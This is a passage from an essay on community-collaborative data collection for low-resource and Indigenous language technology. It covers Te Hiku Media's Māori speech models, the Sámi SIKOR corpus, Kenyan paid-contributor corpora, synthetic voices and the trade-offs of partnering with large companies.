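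Te Hiku tested Whisper and Meta's recogniser alongside its own models on Te Taumata. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, says in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) that Te Hiku's tools recognise Māori better than those of the big technology companies. That is plausible, but Te Hiku chose the test from its own archive and does not share it, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. Because the archive leans towards the northern dialect, the test suits a northern broadcaster, but a school in the South Island would learn less from it.

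As Te Hiku's recogniser got better at transcribing the elders, its accuracy on FLEURS fell. Duncan and colleagues suggest that this is because FLEURS has no speakers like the elders. Similarly, the Jinghpaw translator improved on dialogue while its FLORES+ score fell. Te Hiku's model also lost a little accuracy on younger first-language speakers. The team accepted both losses because it had decided that the elders' speech mattered most.

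ElevenLabs, a voice software company, reports error rates on the Māori part of FLEURS of 15.6% for its own Scribe v1, 36.5% for Whisper large-v3 and 42.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2. These can't be compared with Te Hiku's 10%, which comes from a different test. But Scribe made fewer than half as many errors as Whisper, so a model that beats Whisper may still do worse than other commercial systems. Companies have also released newer models since.

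Te Hiku's model is also much smaller than Whisper, with 120 million parameters to Whisper's 1.55 billion, partly because it covers two languages instead of about a hundred. Its smaller size makes it cheaper to run, which matters to a broadcaster in a poor rural town.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of scraped data and data collected with speakers is an experiment in which Te Hiku trained Whisper further on its own recordings. Mahelona and colleagues found that the new version made far fewer errors and transcribed speech more exactly, so Te Hiku's recordings improved Whisper beyond what it had learned from OpenAI's 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. However, almost any extra Māori speech with correct transcripts would probably have helped. Te Hiku did not train a second model on the same number of scraped hours, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of data is better per hour. Te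 Hiku said it would not use the improved Whisper in its products because of how OpenAI had built the original.

### Sámi publishers and the closed half of a corpus

SIKOR, the Sámi corpus that the Arctic University of Norway builds with the Norwegian Sámi Parliament, relies more on publishers than on volunteers. Wiechetek and colleagues say that Sámi political leaders support the developers, who have promised in return to make their tools publicly available. The developers also made parallel corpora by linking the different language versions of official web pages.

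The corpus has an open part, mostly official documents, and a closed part for copyrighted texts. This split lets a novelist help improve a spelling checker without making the novel public. As a result, however, most of the stiff translated prose is in the open part, which outside developers can use most easily. The newspaper Ávvir's donated volumes and other copyrighted writing are in the closed part.

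Practical and communication problems slowed the collection even after publishers had signed agreements. Good relations also did not guarantee clean text, since the same team's South Sámi texts have many more errors than its Inari Sámi texts.

A large language model may reproduce long passages of a novel it was trained on, which a spelling checker can't do. The writers did not agree to that, so the developers would probably have to ask their permission before training a chatbot on the closed part of the data.

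The small size of the corpus has so far mattered less than one might expect, because the team writes many of its tools as grammatical rules, which don't need millions of sentences of training data. Sámi speakers now have spelling checkers and translation programs that a purely data-driven project could not have built. But Wiechetek and colleagues also say that machine translation and text generation are among the tools that the communities they work with most want, and collaboration has not produced enough text for a good Sámi chatbot.

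### Paid contributors in Kenya

For *Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora*, Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues (2025) collected data in Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo, the research team's home languages. They call all three indigenous to Kenya, though speakers of languages as large as Dholuo do not usually count as an Indigenous people in the sense of the UN Declaration. Kidaw'ida has about half a million speakers but very few publications besides a Bible and a hymn book.

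Contributors got small stipends to write sentences or record conversations, for which the participants signed consent forms. Twelve highly proficient speakers earned a monthly salary to recruit contributors they knew, correct spelling and grammar, and check the translations into Kiswahili. Some people wanted to copy from the Bible, but most Kenyan Bibles are under copyright, so the team told them to use it only as inspiration. For instance, a Bible story might remind someone of an event in their own village.

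In a year the project produced 30,000 sentences in each language, with translations. Contributors also read sentences aloud on Common Voice, Mozilla's public platform for voice recordings. Before they could record, the team had to translate more than 1,000 pieces of the website's text into each language and invent words for terms such as "database" and "download".

| Collection | Hours of speech | Speakers | Average per speaker | Who can use the recordings |
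|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's ten-day campaign | 310 | about 2,500 | 7 minutes | People Te Hiku approves |
| Kidaw'ida | 56 | 24 | 2.3 hours | Anyone |
| Kalenjin | 92 | 41 | 2.2 hours | Anyone |
| Dholuo | 120 | 44 | 2.7 hours | Anyone |

A speech recogniser needs training data from many voices, so 56 hours from 24 people is less useful than 56 hours from 500. The Kenyan team chose people it knew because it cared most about language proficiency, and it doubts that this would work for a much larger project. Many people were excited at first but did not keep contributing, and the team concluded that it would need more money to keep them involved.

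Mbogho and colleagues trained no model and published no independent check of the sentences, so there is no direct evidence yet of how good the data is. Their method should have prevented the worst faults of web text, such as sentences in the wrong language or mismatched translations. But it may have introduced a different fault, because the transcribers replaced words from other languages in the recorded conversations, although Kiswahili words are common in everyday Kidaw'ida. A model trained on this data may therefore do worse on ordinary conversation.

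The project put the voice recordings under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose without naming the source. This makes them as useful as possible, both to a student in Nairobi and to a foreign company that wants to sell a product. Paying people fairly for an afternoon's recording does not by itself give them a say in how it is used. Mbogho and colleagues themselves call for more help from copyright specialists so that language communities benefit and do not lose out.

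### Building a voice

Speech synthesis needs much less data than speech recognition, so it suits small languages better. In 2022 Aidan Pine and colleagues built voices for Kanien'kéha, Gitksan and SENĆOŦEN, three Indigenous languages of Canada, to support language revitalisation. In a listening test with English recordings, a newer type of model trained on one hour of speech sounded about as natural as an older type trained on ten. A community might therefore need a few recording sessions with one good speaker instead of a national campaign. Fluent speakers of the three languages would still have to judge the synthetic voices in their own languages.

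Such judges can be hard to find. *Development of Community-Oriented Text-to-Speech Models for Māori ‘Avaiki Nui (Cook Islands Māori)* describes a voice that researchers made with the community. In one test, a speech recogniser made more errors transcribing the synthetic speech than transcribing recordings of people. This is an easy way to check whether the words are clear, but it can't measure whether the voice sounds like someone from the right island.

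A text-to-speech model from the University of Waikato in New Zealand was the first to speak the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori, according to the university's *A voice for the future* (2025). The model is based on the voice of one language expert, and the university says its speech is hard to tell from the original speaker's. This likeness is a technical success, but it is also the reason to be careful with the model. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Te Taka Keegan, who supervised the work, is not releasing the model and is instead discussing with the speaker's three tribes how they can become its guardians.

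However, guardianship costs money. A company in Wellington donated a year of web hosting and computing power for the Waikato voice. After that, the tribes or the university will have to find somebody else to pay.

### Companies as partners

Large companies now pay for some of this work. AcademicJobs' *University of Waikato Leads Māori-Led Sovereign AI with Dialect Voice Innovation* says Google funded the Waikato voice through an unrestricted grant. If so, Google should have no claim to the voice. Google's charitable arm also helped set up the fund that paid for the Kenyan corpora, and Meta's newer speech project worked with local organisations that paid speakers.

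Microsoft Research's *Paza* presents speech recognisers for six Kenyan languages, including Dholuo and Kalenjin but not Kidaw'ida, the smallest of the three languages that Mbogho and colleagues covered. For Kikuyu and Swahili only, researchers tested early versions on farmers' phones, asked which errors were most disruptive and used the answers in further training. Microsoft credits Common Voice among its sources, so the paid Kenyan contributors may have helped train the recognisers.

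One of Microsoft's three models started from Whisper and another from Meta's recogniser, and Microsoft reports that training on Kenyan speech improved all three. A developer who works closely with speakers may therefore still rely on speech that another company took without asking. It is also harder to measure what collaboration contributes when the finished model depends on both the speakers' data and the earlier data.

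Te Hiku's leaders have long objected to partnerships controlled by outside companies. The Pulitzer Center reports that when the language-learning company Duolingo looked for Māori speakers to work with, Jones complained that outsiders would sell Māori their own language, and Keoni Mahelona compared this to taking people's land and selling it back to them. Paying the speakers would not resolve this objection, because the company would still own the product and set its price. Duncan and colleagues add that engineers who want to be the first to cover every language develop a "saviour" complex and lose sight of whether anyone finds the tools useful.

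Refusing every company would also limit how useful a synthetic voice can be. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, points out that a website that reads text aloud is less useful than having the same voice on everyone's phone, and only a few companies control what phones can do. Jones accepts this and expects Te Hiku will one day have to work with these companies. The disagreement is mostly about who keeps the data and the profits. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2022 that no other organisation had used the Kaitiakitanga licence, which Te Hiku wrote for such deals.

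### What researchers in Australia recommend

Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, interviewed 17 researchers who work in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities on language technology. All 17 said that a project must start with something the community needs, and that outsiders learn what this is only through long relationships. Many advised showing people existing tools and letting them experiment, rather than arriving with a finished solution.

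Several wanted to build for one community first and then offer other communities a "digital shell", a template each can fill with its own language. This would save engineering work without pooling anybody's data. Others warned that apps soon stop working, and said the recordings should go into an archive that people can still open afterwards.

IBM's project at a Guarani Mbya high school near São Paulo followed much of this advice. Pinhanez and colleagues began contacting communities in 2022, and the Tenondé Porã community invited them the next year. In weekly two-hour workshops, students tried prototypes and discussed how to change them, which led to a writing assistant. The students shaped the tool more than the data, since most of the sentences used to build the project's translator came from a linguist's older collection.

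The following table sets the recommendations of Cooper and colleagues beside what some of these projects did.

| Question | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The community, with its representative bodies | The Tenondé Porã community invited IBM's researchers |
| Who leads? | Both sides agree at the start how to make decisions | Te Hiku runs its own projects |
| Who is paid? | None | Kenyan contributors got stipends, and the checkers got salaries |
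| Who keeps the data? | The community owns or co-owns it and can always open it | Te Hiku keeps its recordings; the Kenyan recordings are open to all |
| Who can stop the project? | None | Te Hiku's team held back a model that broke a dialect |

The two gaps matter because a community that can't stop a project has little power over the rest. The June 2026 guidance by Pine and the two language organisations covers both.

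The interviews show what experienced researchers think works, not how well their models perform. Most of the 17 interviewees were not Indigenous, none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, and the team started with people it already knew. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also worked at Google during the study or had worked there before. They want reviewers of research papers to judge how a team worked with a community as well as its models' scores. That would reward good conduct, but a team that treats a community well can still build a useless tool.

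It could also encourage token consultation, in which a developer holds a meeting without changing its plans. To check for this, a reviewer could ask what the team changed in response to the community. Te Hiku, for example, could point to the model it held back. A team that can't name any change has probably only informed the community, not consulted it.

### The cost to small communities

Collaboration takes time even when everyone is willing. New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ signed an agreement in principle with Te Hiku in December 2023 to share archive recordings. The audiovisual archive Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori, and the partners announced their terms nine months later. The terms rule out any financial gain from access to the recordings and cover only material that RNZ had already broadcast. RNZ had never before let anyone use its archive to develop AI tools. The first batch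 was already available to the public, so a scraper could have copied it quickly, but later batches may contain speech that can't be scraped.

Te Hiku's campaign would be hard to repeat in a smaller language. About 190,000 people can hold a conversation in Māori, according to Duncan and colleagues, so roughly 1.3% of them took part. If the same share of 500 South Sámi speakers recorded seven minutes each, six or seven people would produce less than an hour of speech. To reach 310 hours, all 500 would have to read aloud for 37 minutes. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast, has around a dozen speakers, and each would have to read for 26 hours. Caroline and Michael Running Wolf are trying to build a recogniser for Makah, and they say they would not have considered it without Te Hiku's example.

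Researchers can sometimes supplement a small language's data with data from a related language. A researcher in the Cook Islands started from Te Hiku's Māori data and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of Cook Islands Māori. This worked because the languages are closely related and Te Hiku was willing to help. Makah has no close relative with nearly as much recorded speech as Māori.

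Checking transcripts also takes time from the few people who teach the language. If five good teachers each work five days a week and a team takes one of them for a day a week, pupils lose 4% of their teaching, perhaps for a speech recogniser that no one in the community asked for. Paying the teacher is fair, but it doesn't replace the lost teaching.

Sometimes the right result is no model. Te Hiku tried to make a Māori voice assistant and did not release it because the speech was not good enough. The Algonquian organisations that turned down a translation project did not want a model at the time. A funder that pays only for finished datasets gives researchers a reason to keep asking after they have been turned down. Paying for the first year of meetings, whether or not a dataset follows, would help.
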